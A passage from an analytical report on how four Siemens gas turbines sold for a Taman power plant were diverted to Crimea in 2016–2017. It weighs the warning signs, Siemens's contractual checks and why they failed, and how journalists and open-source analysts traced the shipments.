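A record of 9 February 2016 lists Interautomatika, in which Siemens held 45.72%, among the bidders for the first version of these tenders, which openly named Sevastopol and Simferopol. Two Siemens employees sat on Interautomatika's supervisory board. Supervisory boards do not normally see every bid, so this does not prove that anyone at Siemens in Munich knew. But Interautomatika had the specifications of the Crimean plants several months before the turbines were delivered, and could have recognised which turbine they were for.

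### June to August 2016: no bidders at Taman

Companies had from 20 to 24 June 2016 to bid for the Taman plant. Three had qualified, but none submitted a bid.

There is a plausible commercial reason for this, although it looks damning for a project that already had turbines on order. A bidder for the full 450 MW had to put up security of about 3.8 billion roubles, or show that it or a guarantor owned at least 2,250 MW of generating capacity. The winner had to start supplying power on 1 January 2019 or pay penalties. Four sources at utility companies told Reuters reporter Anastasia Lyrchikova that the financial terms were worse than they had first seemed.

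The project was also still possible. Maxim Bystrov, who headed the electricity market's industry body, had said before the deadline that the government might award the plant without a tender. Lyrchikova's sources named Technopromexport as the candidate, and its manager in Simferopol, Vladimir Golubnichy, seemed happy with the idea. A direct award would have given two of the turbines a lawful destination but left the other two without one.

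In August, *Crimea power project finalizes plan to use turbines from Siemens* (Zverev and Stolyarov, 2016), a Reuters report, cited three new sources: a person on the Crimean project, an employee of a company working alongside Technopromexport, and someone from a firm that had bid for the construction work. All three said that the plants were compatible only with Siemens turbines and that the builders planned to install the ones from SGTT. One thought the turbines could arrive within two months. The reporters also found that the turbines' technical details were blacked out in the public copies of the construction tender. Siemens categorically denied any intention to supply Crimea, and Zverev and Stolyarov noted that there was no suggestion it knew of the plan.

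These sources had different jobs from the sources Vedomosti had described a year earlier, and they based their claim on the engineering of the plants. The two reports are therefore less likely to have come from the same rumour.

### September 2016 to April 2017: bankruptcy, an auction and new stories

Bankruptcy proceedings against OAO Technopromexport began in February 2016. KHPG relays Maskalevych's account that Rostec, the company's parent, initiated them. From 12 March an interim manager, Yuriy Kalakutin, oversaw the company's affairs. The company blamed the American sanctions for the bankruptcy, which is plausible because sanctions frighten away customers and banks. But the sanctions came two months after the company had agreed to sell the turbines, so they can't have been the reason for that sale. Kalakutin later asked for nine of the twelve invoices to be voided because they were dated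 after his appointment and he had not consented to them.

On 16 September 2016 OAO Technopromexport announced that it would auction the four turbines, starting at €166.7 million, but nobody bid. The company said it was selling them because it could not compete for the Taman plant while in bankruptcy proceedings.

The starting price was high. It worked out at €41.7 million per turbine, about 49% above SGTT's price but only 9% more than OOO Technopromexport had agreed to pay with tax included. Euromaidan Press overstates the markup in calling the price almost twice what the turbines had cost. A company that really needed money could have started lower, but the price does not prove that the sale was a sham.

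The main problem with the auction was that, by September 2016, OAO Technopromexport had already sold and invoiced everything it was offering. An anonymous commenter on Vedomosti's website wrote in November that a company representative had admitted this in court and described the auction as a way to "monitor the market". The comment is poor evidence, but the invoices in the February 2017 filing also indicate an earlier sale.

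In July 2017, Technopromexport claimed that it had held the auction, that Siemens had declined to buy the turbines, and that they had then gone to another company, according to UNIAN's *Russia's TPE says Siemens declined to buy back turbines*. But Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Technopromexport finally admits turbines in occupied Crimea are from Siemens* reports that the other company had bought them 11 months before the auction.

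Even without knowing this, an outsider had reason to worry about the auction. The terms required any buyer to promise not to use the turbines at plants directly connected to the Crimean grid or built only to supply Crimea. Mark Karetin, a Moscow lawyer, told Vedomosti that a buyer could still take them to Crimea and face the sanctions itself, while Rostec would be protected from claims. In December 2016, according to KHPG, Maskalevych made a similar argument that whoever bought the assets of a bankrupt company could refuse to honour its contract with Siemens. Both men described how a change of owner could weaken the promise, apparently without knowing that the owner had already changed.

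In the following months Russian officials kept changing the explanation. On 27 December 2016 Chemezov said that Technopromexport had bought four turbines, two for Taman and two for Grozny, the capital of Chechnya. The number for Taman finally matched the size of the plan there. But Grozny is outside the Krasnodar region, so sending the other two there would also have broken the contract.

In February 2017 Chemezov said that Rostec was trying to get turbines for Crimea from Iran, where, according to Kommersant, the manufacturer Mapna built them under a Siemens licence. OOO Technopromexport later claimed that it had designed the Crimean plants around Mapna's machines. This is the best innocent explanation for why the plants matched the Siemens turbines so closely, and it might have reassured a seller that heard it in 2015. By April 2017 it was harder to believe. Novak admitted that the plants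 had trouble getting equipment and that one option was to use machines already in storage in Russia. Two weeks later Alexei Chaliy, a Crimean politician, told Reuters that the plants "were designed for Siemens turbines" and that he had warned of problems in 2014.

### How strong each sign was

The table lists the signs from strongest to weakest. A sign ranks high if it pointed specifically to Crimea and had no good innocent explanation.

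| Sign | When outsiders could know | Best innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resale to the builder of the Crimean plants | February 2017 at the earliest, from the bankruptcy filing | Internal reorganisation, which does not explain the choice of company |
| Crimean control-system tenders reissued for "Taman" | 31 March 2016 | A reused template, which does not explain the 940 MW |
| Four units for a plant with room for two | January 2016; less clearly from June 2015 | Two spare turbines for resale |
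| Press sources naming Crimea | 30 June 2015 and 5 August 2016 | Mistaken or hostile sources |
| Interautomatika's bid | 9 February 2016 | A part-owned company acting on its own |
| Auction of the turbines | September 2016; the earlier sale only later | A bankrupt company raising money |
| No bids for the Taman plant | June 2016 | Poor financial terms and a possible direct award |
| Buyer's bankruptcy | February 2016 | American sanctions |

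The only lawful explanation left for the second pair of turbines was that they were spare. Russia, however, had 30 to 40 GW more generating capacity than it needed, and the energy analyst Aleksei Presnov told the BBC in 2017 that demand for new turbines was close to zero. He exaggerated somewhat, since in December of that year Siemens (2017) announced a €380 million order for a combined-cycle plant in Tatarstan. But a buyer there could order from the manufacturer, with a service agreement, and had little reason to take second-hand machines built for the seismic conditions and climate of Krasnodar.

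These signs look more obvious in hindsight than they were at the time. Euromaidan Press assembled its chronology in July 2017, when it already knew where the turbines were and could search backwards through hundreds of Russian procurement notices. Few outsiders would have done so in 2016. Siemens would have needed much less effort to spot the signs. It knew the number of turbines from its own contract, had a sales organisation in Russia that followed power-plant tenders as part of its work, and owned nearly half of a company that had bid in one of those tenders.

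The dates also matter for the two legal thresholds in the Crimea regulation. After the Vedomosti report of June 2015, it was hard to claim that there was no reasonable cause to suspect diversion. It is less clear whether there were reasonable grounds to determine that the turbines would go to Crimea, but the reissued tenders made a strong case for this from 31 March 2016, before the turbines were delivered that summer.

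## 2015 to 2017: the checks Siemens made and why they failed

*Siemens sees itself as a victim in the Crimean affair* (Bushuev, 2017) quotes a company representative who said Siemens had "actively worked against" the risk of its turbines reaching Crimea. That is partly true. Siemens restricted the buyer by contract, collected written promises, reportedly sent a delegation to see the turbines and refused to ship some parts. But only the refusal made the Crimean plants harder to build, and it came after SGTT had handed over the turbines.

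### "No reason to believe"

On 30 June 2015, the day Vedomosti reported the sale, a Siemens spokeswoman told The Moscow Times that the company would abide by the sanctions and could not discuss individual contracts. Two days later, Siemens said it had "no reason to believe" the turbines were going to Crimea. It gave much the same answer when Reuters asked again in 2016.

These statements described what Siemens knew, so they were only as reliable as the inquiries behind them. Joe Kaeser, the chief executive, told Der Spiegel in September 2017 that the company had investigated the rumours "very carefully" before the handover and found no evidence. Euromaidan Press' *Siemens CEO’s cheap excuses for Crimea sanctions breach VS the facts* reprints the exchange and disputes it claim by claim. Kaeser did not say who had investigated or where they had looked. If Siemens had asked the buyer, it would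 have received a denial, but if it had read OOO Technopromexport's tenders, it would have found the Sevastopol plant's contract number on documents for "Taman1".

The wording of Siemens's public denials also left gaps. Before the sale became public, Siemens's president had promised that "German Siemens" would not help build power plants in Crimea. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, pointed out in 2015 that this left a loophole for a joint venture with a factory in Russia. Junge Welt's *Siemens-Turbinen auf der Krim?* (2016) reports that a spokesman extended the denial to subsidiaries in August 2016. The extended denial still covered only deliveries by Siemens companies, so Siemens could keep to it while its customer moved the turbines to Crimea.

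Siemens says it saw the first reliable signs of a breach in September 2016. In March 2017, Nikolai Rotmistrov, its manager in Russia, still told Reuters that Taman was Russian territory and that "we do not violate sanctions", according to UNIAN. He was right about the law, but Siemens had already stopped deliveries because it doubted that anyone was building a plant in Taman.

### Consent clauses and satellite images

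The contract covered later moves as well as the original destination. Any change of location needed Siemens's written consent, which the buyer never requested, company spokesman Philipp Encz said in Interfax-Ukraine's *Siemens turbines were to be shipped only to Taman under contract* (2017). Another clause barred the buyer from passing the turbines to third parties without permission. A Siemens spokesman called this clause standard, according to *Germany Questions Siemens on Equipment That Made It to Crimea*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business.

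A consent clause alerts the seller only if the buyer asks for consent. Siemens could learn nothing from the lack of a request, because a buyer would not ask whether it was keeping the turbines at Taman or secretly moving them. In October 2015, ten months before it received the turbines, OAO Technopromexport had agreed to resell them.

On 26 April 2016, Vedomosti asked Dietrich Moeller, the head of Siemens in Russia, how he could guarantee that the turbines would stay out of Crimea. He said that they were 15 metres long and 5 metres across, and that their location was "visible from space". An object that size covers about 30 pixels by 10 in an image with half-metre pixels, so an analyst who knew where to look might well spot one in the open. But a turbine under a roof would not show up in such an image, and SGTT handed these over at a warehouse. In Euromaidan Press's account of the interview,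 Moeller did not mention anyone assigned to look for them.

### The last written confirmation

A Siemens official in Munich told DW on 10 October 2016 that the customer had confirmed in writing, immediately before shipment, that the turbines would stay at the agreed location. Kaeser later said the customer had done this several times. Siemens told the German news agency dpa that the letters had specifically ruled out Crimea, according to Fox Business' *Germany's Siemens says Russia sent turbines to Crimea*.

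The confirmation showed only that the buyer was still willing to sign. A buyer planning a diversion had good reason to sign, because it would have lost the turbines by refusing. For the same reason, several letters from one company were hardly better evidence than one. The letters did have legal value, because they made the breach easier to prove in court and would help Siemens argue that it had no reasonable cause to suspect a diversion.

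The contract terms might have been more useful if someone had checked the site they named. According to the official in Munich, the contract allowed the turbines only near Rayevskaya, a village in the Krasnodar region. Euromaidan Press searched official plans and energy maps for a power station there and found only an existing substation and a planned 220-kilovolt line. An engineer could have visited the site before the handover. Kaeser told Der Spiegel that there had been a designated site with some initial preparations. When the interviewer objected that no earth had been moved there, he replied that this had become apparent only long after the purchase. The purchase was in March 2015, so his answer leaves open whether Siemens knew before the handover.

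The date of the handover makes this harder to excuse. Siemens first told the Wall Street Journal that it had delivered the turbines to a St Petersburg warehouse in June 2016, then corrected the month to August. The tender to build the Taman plant, which the turbines were meant for, had failed on 24 June because nobody bid. SGTT released the turbines at least five weeks after this became public. By September, Siemens was citing the lack of activity at the site as a reason to doubt the buyer, but the site is unlikely to have been busier in August.

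The company that gave the confirmation also probably no longer owned the turbines, at least on paper. OAO Technopromexport issued its last invoices to OOO Technopromexport on 14 July, weeks before the handover. Siemens kept asking where the turbines would go, but it also needed to know who would own them. A request for the plant's construction contract or for proof of who would operate the plant would have been much harder to satisfy with a letter.

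Siemens and the buyer had agreed on delivery to the warehouse, so Siemens handed over the turbines in the city where SGTT was based, at the other end of European Russia from Taman. After that, Kaeser said, "we no longer had physical control".

### Putin's reported promise

On 20 July 2017 the German business weekly WirtschaftsWoche reported that President Putin had personally promised Sigmar Gabriel, at a small meeting in late September 2016, that the turbines would not end up in Crimea. Gabriel was economy minister at the time of the meeting and foreign minister when the story came out (The Jordan Times, *Crimean scandal prompts Siemens to retreat from Russian energy*, 2017). Euromaidan Press dates the meeting to 21 September, when Gabriel was in Moscow.

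Neither government has confirmed the promise. Putin's spokesman declined to comment, and the German government told the Bundestag that the details of such talks were confidential. The magazine had also reported that the German government passed the promise on to Siemens. The government gave the same answer when asked whether it had done so.

If Putin did make the promise, he was the person best placed to keep it, since Rostec could hardly have defied him. But he had also promised Crimea a stable power supply, and these were the only turbines Russia had for the job. The German side had no way to verify his assurance and no agreed penalty if he broke it. By then the buyer had the turbines, and Siemens could withhold only the remaining equipment.

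The report suggests that someone had warned the minister of a problem, because a minister would not normally bring up four turbines with a president. Beck and colleagues asked the government what information it had before the meeting, and it would not say. The timing fits Siemens's own account of when it became suspicious. Siemens does not seem to have been reassured, because it was still holding back equipment in November and the following March.

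### A visit to Taman

An anonymous source told the newspaper Kommersant in November 2016 that the buyer had shipped the turbines to the Krasnodar region two weeks earlier, on 28 October. The source said that Siemens had asked for confirmation that the turbines were at Taman, and that a Siemens delegation had then got permission to visit. Euromaidan Press relays this account, which has no other source. Siemens declined to comment on the account, which does not include what the delegation saw.

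Even if the delegation found all four turbines at Taman, Siemens would have learned very little about the buyer's plans, because Taman was both the declared destination and a convenient port for Crimea. The turbines would have been there that autumn whether the buyer meant to build at Taman or to ship them across the strait. Reuters' sources later said that the turbines unloaded at Sevastopol had come from Taman.

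The ground around the turbines was better evidence, because a genuine project would have had foundations, or at least a contractor preparing to lay them. Euromaidan Press asks why a company that said it was too short of money to bid for the Taman plant would pay to ship turbines to a place where nobody was building. Siemens may have wondered the same thing, since it kept withholding parts.

The visit's findings were also out of date almost at once. The first photographs of what looked like the turbines in Sevastopol appeared on 29 June 2017, eight months after the shipment to Taman. Repeated visits could have detected the move sooner, but Siemens needed permission for each one and had no power to stop a ship. There were also hints in public documents. On 17 March 2017, OOO Technopromexport published insurance specifications that named Power Machines as the supplier of the gas turbines for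 both Crimean plants. Power Machines' only known source of gas turbines that size was SGTT.

Operating data might have given Siemens a more lasting check. Foreign manufacturers could receive data directly from their turbines in Russia, which would help them notice one running in the wrong place. But on 3 July 2017, the news site RBC reported that the Russian energy ministry would collect the data in Russian centres and send it abroad only after processing. A source close to the ministry told RBC that this had nothing to do with Crimea. In any case, the data could not have helped Siemens until someone had installed a turbine and switched it on.

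### Why holding back parts delayed the plants but did not stop them

Siemens told Bushuev that it stopped all deliveries when it saw that construction at Taman was on hold. It had already shipped the turbines but still had auxiliary equipment. According to Kommersant's source, nobody could assemble the turbines without that equipment.

The buyer's reaction suggests that withholding the equipment hurt. On 10 November 2016 OAO Technopromexport accused Siemens's Russian business of "impeding" shipments, according to Energy Voice's *Power plant firm claims Siemens impeding shipping gas turbine equipment*. It announced that the St Petersburg police were looking into SGTT, and its lawyers called the withholding fraud. It also warned that Siemens could face criminal cases and a ban from the Russian market. Siemens held out, and in March 2017 Technopromexport was still complaining that equipment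 it had paid for was in Siemens's warehouses. Euromaidan Press places these warehouses in Germany, which would explain why pressure from the Russian police did not get the parts released.

In December 2016 Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, postponed the completion of the Crimean plants from late 2017 to mid-2018 and blamed late equipment. That was probably only one cause, since sources on the project told Reuters that fear of sanctions had delayed delivery of the turbines for more than a year. But Rostec was looking for turbines in Iran in early 2017, which it would have had less reason to do if the Siemens turbines had been ready to install.

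Withholding the parts could not stop the project because Russia could replace them. Technopromexport said in June 2017 that Russian factories and engineering companies had modernised the turbines it was using, and Kyiv Post's *Siemens takes four decisive steps in reaction to Crimea situation* reproduces a statement in which Siemens itself called them "locally modified". Siemens compared having the turbines without its help to having only the motor of a car, but the motor was the one part Russian industry could not build. If SGTT had kept the turbines and shipped the auxiliary equipment, Rostec could not have used it.

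The same problem undid the safeguard that Siemens had described to the German government in 2015, that its own technicians would confirm the turbines' location when putting them into service. In July 2017 Siemens announced that it would provide no installation, commissioning support or warranty for turbines diverted to Crimea. But UNIAN's *Firm part-owned by Siemens hired to help install turbines in Crimea* relays a Reuters report in which three sources said that Interautomatika, which Siemens partly owned, was one of the firms hired for that work. Interautomatika had also helped to refit the turbines between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, according to a Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung report cited in a Deutscher Bundestag question by Beck and colleagues. By February 2019 DW was reporting that the turbines were in the new Crimean plants.

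### Who refused the buy-back?

In a July 2017 statement relayed by UNIAN, Technopromexport claimed that it had officially offered to sell the turbines to Siemens in 2016 and that Siemens had declined. Kommersant's source had already said in November 2016 that Siemens had turned down an offer to take back the equipment and return the money, so Technopromexport did not invent the story after the scandal broke.

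On 21 July 2017 Siemens said that it had "renewed its offer to buy back the equipment and annul the original contract". The word "renewed" implies an earlier offer, but Siemens gave no date for it. It could have made that offer in 2016 or only a few weeks before this statement.

The two accounts may describe different proposals. OAO Technopromexport's auction in September 2016 started at €166.7 million, about €55 million more than the turbines had cost. Declining to bid at that price is very different from refusing to take the turbines back and refund the original price. Kommersant's source described something closer to a refund. If the source is right, Siemens passed up its best chance to recover the turbines at a time when it already distrusted the buyer.

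Technopromexport's version also has a problem, because the company that supposedly made the offer had already sold the turbines to its sister company, OOO Technopromexport, and could not have returned them without that company's agreement. Siemens might have had good reason to doubt the offer, or might not have known about the problem. The letters would settle most of this if they show the price, the date and which Technopromexport company made the offer.

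### A test that both kinds of buyer could pass

A check is useful if it would give different results for an honest buyer and a dishonest one. Most of Siemens's checks would have given the same result for both.

| Safeguard | Who supplied the evidence | Honest buyer | Buyer planning a diversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent clause | Buyer | Makes no request | Makes no request |
| Written confirmation | Buyer | Signs | Signs |
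| Putin's reported promise | Russian president | Promise given | Promise given |
| Site visit, looking at the turbines | Siemens staff | Turbines at Taman | Turbines at Taman |
| Site visit, looking at the ground | Siemens staff | Building work or firm plans | Empty site |
| Satellite images | Anyone who looked | Turbines at Taman | Turbines in Crimea, after the move |
| Commissioning | Siemens technicians | Calls them to Taman | Hires someone else |

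The best check available before the handover was to see whether construction had started at the site, and Siemens could have done this while SGTT still had the turbines. Siemens seems to have noticed that the site was idle a few weeks too late. Legitimate projects also run late, so an empty site was a better reason to postpone delivery than to make an accusation. The last two safeguards could reveal a diversion but not prevent one, because after August 2016 Siemens had no guard or lock on the turbines and no legal custody of them.

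### Deceived, negligent or complicit

Siemens says that its customer deceived it, and there is good evidence for this. The buyer signed confirmations that proved false and resold the turbines without asking for Siemens's consent. In its lawsuit, Siemens argued that SGTT would "obviously" not have made the deal if it had known the real destination. The German government told parliament in September 2017 that the two Technopromexport companies were responsible for moving the turbines in breach of contract. In July 2017, Siemens said its investigation had found no sign that it had violated export controls, but this is weaker evidence because Siemens was investigating itself.

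The sums involved also suggest that Siemens did not break the sanctions deliberately. Its sales in Russia were €1.2 billion a year, about 2% of its total. Even Euromaidan Press, which believes that Siemens probably did break the sanctions deliberately, concedes that a €213 million contract was not worth an international scandal.

The buyer hid some facts from Siemens, but the failed tender and the excess capacity were public, and the case for negligence rests on them. The Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group argued in July 2017 that Siemens had handed over the turbines with no evidence that the buyer would install them at Taman. Kaeser defended the sale by saying that Siemens had clear contractual partners, project financing and a designated site. By the handover, however, the partner was in bankruptcy proceedings, no investor had bid for the plant and nobody had a contract to build it.

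Siemens had a commercial reason to go ahead. If it had refused to deliver goods to a state-owned customer on suspicion alone, it would have risked a lawsuit, and within three months that customer had reported SGTT to the police for withholding only parts. This makes the decision easier to understand, but a seller that had noticed the warning signs and judged them too expensive to act on would probably have done the same.

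The most serious possibility is that people at Siemens knew where the turbines were going. Euromaidan Press says it is likely that Siemens and Russia reached an agreement at a very high level, and that the buyer's bankruptcy was arranged so that Siemens could blame a defunct company. It suggests that Siemens hoped for business from the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline in return, but offers no document or witness for this.

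Euromaidan Press has stronger evidence about the companies. Interautomatika bid for work on the Crimean plants six months before the handover. Euromaidan Press also found that a company called Siemens Gas Turbine Technology had bid in August 2015 to supply steam turbines to OOO Technopromexport, which disqualified it. The article identifies the bidder as a Czech company separate from SGTT. If the bidder belonged to Siemens, someone in the group had read the specifications of four 235 MW units for a second Technopromexport company a year before the handover. Those documents named Taman, though, so they would have been a reason to ask questions but not proof of a plan to supply Crimea.

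The withheld parts are the best evidence against a plot by Siemens's leadership. A company that wanted the turbines running in Crimea would not have withheld the equipment needed to assemble them while its customer threatened it with prosecution. Euromaidan Press replies that Siemens may have changed its mind, or that a different level of management had become involved. The second explanation is plausible, and it means the three readings can be true of different people. Some employees could have known about Crimea while managers above them failed to ask and headquarters believed the buyer's letters. In 2019 Kaeser spoke of "the failure of an individual", but he was defending his other Russian partners from collective blame, so he probably meant the customer rather than one of his own staff.

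Public documents show what a careful seller could have found, so a reader can judge fairly well whether Siemens was deceived or negligent. It is much harder to tell from them whether Siemens was negligent or knew about the diversion, since either could have led to the same handover in August 2016. The German government declined to say whether Siemens should have noticed the signs and left the question to prosecutors, who later charged individuals.

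Internal records could show whether Siemens knew about the diversion, was negligent or was deceived. The design data that SGTT's engineers received might show whether they were planning for site conditions at Taman or Sevastopol. Minutes and emails could show what the Siemens members of Interautomatika's board heard about its Crimean bid, who approved the August handover and what that person had been told about the failed tender. A record of an employee discussing the Crimean plants as the turbines' destination before the handover would be evidence of knowledge. A file with the buyer's letters but no record of a site visit would point to negligence. Forged permits or a staged building site would make Siemens's claim of deception much stronger.

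## Summer 2017: how the diversion was exposed

The turbines reached Crimea by sea in two pairs, on 27 June and 8 July 2017. Photographs of each pair were online within two days, but Siemens took 13 days to confirm each arrival.

### The "TPE-180" tenders

By June 2017 OOO Technopromexport needed paperwork for its four turbines, which it did not want to call Siemens machines. On 2 June it published a tender for someone to check four "gas turbine modules of the TPE-180 series" against the technical rules of the Customs Union, a trade bloc that included Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. TPE is the company's abbreviation, so the name suggested that it had made the modules itself, although it was an engineering contractor with no factories.

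Six days later the company revealed the turbine model in a second tender, for technical documents on four 235 MW combined-cycle units. According to Euromaidan Press, the tender's list of each unit's components included an SGT-2000E gas turbine and an SGen5-100A generator, both Siemens models, along with a steam turbine from Power Machines and a boiler from a Rosatom company. Technopromexport had blacked out the turbine's details in its 2016 construction tender. It could hardly do that in the second tender, because the contractor had to know which turbine it was documenting.

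The newspaper Kommersant found the tenders because Technopromexport had to make such purchases on public electronic platforms. It reported them on 15 and 16 June, according to Euromaidan Press' *Powering the Anschluss*. Rostec and the energy ministry declined to comment.

The tenders were strong evidence of which turbines the builder of the Crimean plants had, though they did not show where the turbines were. Kommersant reported on the tenders at least nine days before the tug that apparently took the first pair to Crimea left port on 25 June. Siemens could have sued in that time but did not go to court until 11 July. An earlier lawsuit might also have failed, but Siemens would have been asking a judge to keep the turbines in Taman, which is easier than getting them back from Crimea.

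### Sevastopol, 27 June to 5 July

On 29 June, photographs of large objects under tarpaulins appeared on "Construction, Trucks, and Machinery", a page about construction in Crimea on the Russian social network VKontakte. According to EnergyWatch's *Siemens turbines turn up in Crimea despite sanctions*, the caption mentioned only a new arrival for the Sevastopol power plant, and the pictures made headlines after the photographer added more information. In a video posted online, a narrator said the cargo had come ashore at Kamyshov Bay in Sevastopol.

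On 5 July Reuters published a report by Anton Zverev, Anastasia Lyrchikova and Gleb Stolyarov, who had all covered the project in 2016. Someone close to the project, an official in Crimea's energy sector and an employee of a company involved all told Reuters that Siemens turbines had arrived in Crimea. The person close to the project also gave the model, SGT5-2000E, and the port of arrival. That person and the official said the turbines had come from Taman. Reuters could not determine whether Siemens had known about the move or condoned it.

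Kateryna Yaresko, an analyst with the monitoring group at the website Black Sea News, then worked out how the turbines had travelled. Euromaidan Press' *Two more Siemens turbines delivered to occupied Crimea by same company* sets out her evidence, which includes records from MarineTraffic, a ship-tracking website. A tug called Squall left Port Kavkaz, on the Russian side of the Kerch Strait, early on 25 June. It made a 9-kilometre detour to the north-east and docked at Kamyshov Bay on the evening of 27 June.

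The detour makes sense if the tug was collecting a barge. Yaresko identified the barge as Damen Riverstar 3, a pontoon for oversized cargo. Its owner, Sovfracht, was a Russian shipping company under US sanctions. A user of SkyscraperCity, an online construction forum, had already mentioned the pontoon on 30 June, the day after the photographs appeared.

A ship's track shows where a tug went but not what it was towing. Squall and the same pontoon had brought five transformers to Kamyshov Bay on 29 May, so the June voyage alone would have proved little. Together with the photographs, the June track gave a likely arrival date and a starting point that matched what Reuters' sources had said.

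### Feodosia, 6 to 13 July

The publicity did not stop the shipment of the second pair of turbines. Squall sailed with them from Port Kavkaz before dawn on 6 July, the morning after Reuters' report, and made a similar detour. It entered Feodosia, a port in eastern Crimea, early on 8 July.

Roadworks in Feodosia had been a sign of the diversion. On 29 June the local gas company closed half of a boulevard to raise a pipe over the road, explaining that "oversized equipment" for the Simferopol power plant had to pass underneath. Euromaidan Press later noted that a local news site had reported the work.

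InformNapalm, a group that investigates Russian operations using open sources, published photographs of the cargo taken in Feodosia on 8 July. That day a SkyscraperCity user posted what he said were stills from a webcam in the town. The tug Squall was the only ship to leave the port that day, which links it to the cargo in the pictures.

Reuters had its own footage of the port by 9 July and reported the second delivery three days later in *Russia appears to deliver more turbines to Crimea* (2017). Its reporters saw four cylindrical objects, several metres long, under blue and grey tarpaulins. Workers around the objects on 11 July wore the same blue uniforms that the reporters had seen at both Crimean power plant sites.

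Armed men kept the reporters out of the port. On the evening of 12 July, a convoy of police cars and jeeps escorted one set of equipment away. When Reuters asked a Crimean official whether these were Siemens turbines, he replied, "Come on, we can't talk about that. You understand: sanctions, Siemens."

### How observers identified the turbines

The tarpaulins hid any maker's plate or serial number, so observers had to combine several weaker kinds of evidence.

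The first evidence was the shape and size of the cargo. A Siemens set has two large parts, the turbine and its generator, so four cylinders would make two sets. The objects at Feodosia matched published photographs of Siemens equipment, and the Sevastopol cargo looked the same. But Reuters said it had no independent confirmation of what was under the covers.

The turbines' shape alone could not rule out Mapna, Siemens's reported licensee in Iran, as their maker. But on 6 July Technopromexport announced that its talks with Mapna had failed, which left a Siemens machine as the only realistic candidate. The June tenders and Reuters' source pointed to the same model.

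This still did not prove that they were the four turbines sold for Taman, since other Siemens turbines were running in Russian power plants. But Rostec had searched for a spare one for two years without success, according to Euromaidan Press, and two of Reuters' sources had traced the first pair to Taman. The circumstantial case was strong by 5 July for the first pair and by 12 July for the second.

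Siemens could have helped identify the turbines by comparing the photographs with its own drawings. On 13 July TASS, the Russian state news agency, asked Siemens spokesman Wolfram Trost whether the turbines were easy to recognise by eye. He said there were "some external features" but declined to speculate.

### What Siemens and Russia said at each stage

| Date | Evidence already public | Siemens | Russian side |
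| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 July | June tenders, Sevastopol photographs, three anonymous sources | It has not delivered turbines to Crimea | Technopromexport declines to comment |
| 6–7 July | Little new | "No credible evidence" of deliveries | Technopromexport bought four turbines on the secondary market |
| 10 July | First photographs from Feodosia | At least two turbines are in Crimea | The Kremlin calls the turbines Russian-made |
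| 12–13 July | Reporters' sighting of the second pair | Two are in Crimea, and the rest is speculation | Technopromexport declines to comment |
| 21 July | Ship tracks, footage of equipment leaving Feodosia | All four are in Crimea | The Kremlin calls it a matter for the companies |
| 28 July | Siemens's own confirmation | No change | Technopromexport admits that they are the turbines it bought from Siemens |

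On 5 July, Siemens denied that it had delivered turbines to Crimea. This was accurate, but nobody had accused Siemens of delivering them. Trost cited client confidentiality and would not say whether the company knew the turbines were there.

Euromaidan Press also dates Siemens's "no reason to believe" denial of July 2015 to 6 July 2017, perhaps by mistake.

The statement of 7 July is harder to defend. In UNIAN's *Siemens says investigating reports its turbines sent to Crimea*, Siemens calls the reports "rumors" and announces a task force to investigate them. The evidence was stronger than rumour, though it might not have satisfied a court. Siemens could have asked Technopromexport that week to show it the turbines at Taman. An honest customer could easily have agreed, and a refusal would have suggested that the turbines were elsewhere. Siemens did not mention such a request in its statement.

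On 10 July Siemens announced that "reliable sources" had told it of the move. In the statement, quoted in domain-b's *Siemens vows legal action as gas turbines diverted to Crimea* (2017), Siemens did not name the sources or say when they had come forward. It referred to "at least two" of the four turbines, which could also have covered the pair that InformNapalm had shown at Feodosia two days earlier. But three days later Trost told TASS that reports of a second pair were only speculation.

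Siemens had some reason to be careful, since it had just sued its customer and would have to prove its allegations. But the public evidence for the second pair of turbines was much like the evidence for the first, and also included eyewitness reporting from the port. On 21 July, Siemens accepted that all four turbines were in Crimea and announced new controls on its Russian business.

Max Anderl, a fund manager at UBS, a large Siemens shareholder, praised the company's "quick reaction time" that day, according to The Jordan Times. Siemens confirmed that two turbines had been moved to Crimea five days after Reuters' first report, and confirmed all four after 16 days. That is fairly quick for a large company in a legal dispute, but Siemens was reacting to what others had discovered.

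### The "secondary market" and the "modernised" turbines

In its first explanation, on 6 July, Technopromexport said that it had bought four turbines on the secondary market and that Russian factories and engineering companies had modernised them. Reuters' *Russian firm says bought turbines for Crimea on secondary market* (2017) noted that the company did not name the maker or the seller.

The claim was technically true but misleading, because OOO Technopromexport had bought the turbines from its sister company, OAO Technopromexport. Siemens told Bushuev that it doubted there was any market for used equipment of this kind.

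The claim that the turbines had become a different product has less support. A company representative told the news site Life that the turbines had changed too much to carry the original maker's name. But other representatives confirmed to a Sevastopol news site that the turbines came from Siemens, and said the modernisation would spare Siemens trouble over sanctions. Euromaidan Press relays both accounts, along with those of two sources who spoke to the Russian news site RBC. One described a thorough redesign in Rostec's factories. The other, who was close to Technopromexport, said that there had been no serious modernisation and that the story of one was meant to protect Siemens.

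The second source is more convincing. The June tenders still listed a Siemens turbine and a Siemens generator in each "TPE-180". The turbines' reported movements also left little time for a factory rebuild. They were in St Petersburg in August 2016 and reportedly in the Krasnodar region by late October, and two left Taman the following June. Rostec would have had to finish the work in under three months or haul the 189-tonne machines back to a factory. Replacing the control systems, which RBC's sources also mentioned, would have been much easier near the port.

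Even if a Russian factory had later rebuilt the turbines thoroughly, that would have done little to protect Siemens, because its legal position under the Crimea regulation depended on what it had sold and what it had reason to suspect.

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov gave a different account on 10 July, saying that Crimea was getting Russian-made turbines assembled from Russian components. The turbines were arguably Russian-made if SGTT had built them in St Petersburg, but the claim about components was not defensible, because only a little over half of SGTT's production was local, according to *In Siemens Turbines Scandal, Russia Has Most to Lose* (Ruvinsky, 2017).

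Technopromexport later undermined both parts of Peskov's claim. On 28 July a company representative acknowledged that the turbines in Crimea were the ones Technopromexport had bought from Siemens in 2015, Euromaidan Press reports. In November its lawyer told a Moscow court that the turbines were made in Germany and that Siemens AG had sent them to Russia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Crimean turbines manufactured in Germany, not Russia, as previously believed* (2017). The lawyer was arguing against Siemens and had a motive to stress Siemens's role, but the statement fits the German prosecutors' later allegation that the turbines were shipped from Hamburg.

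### Who found the turbines, and how late

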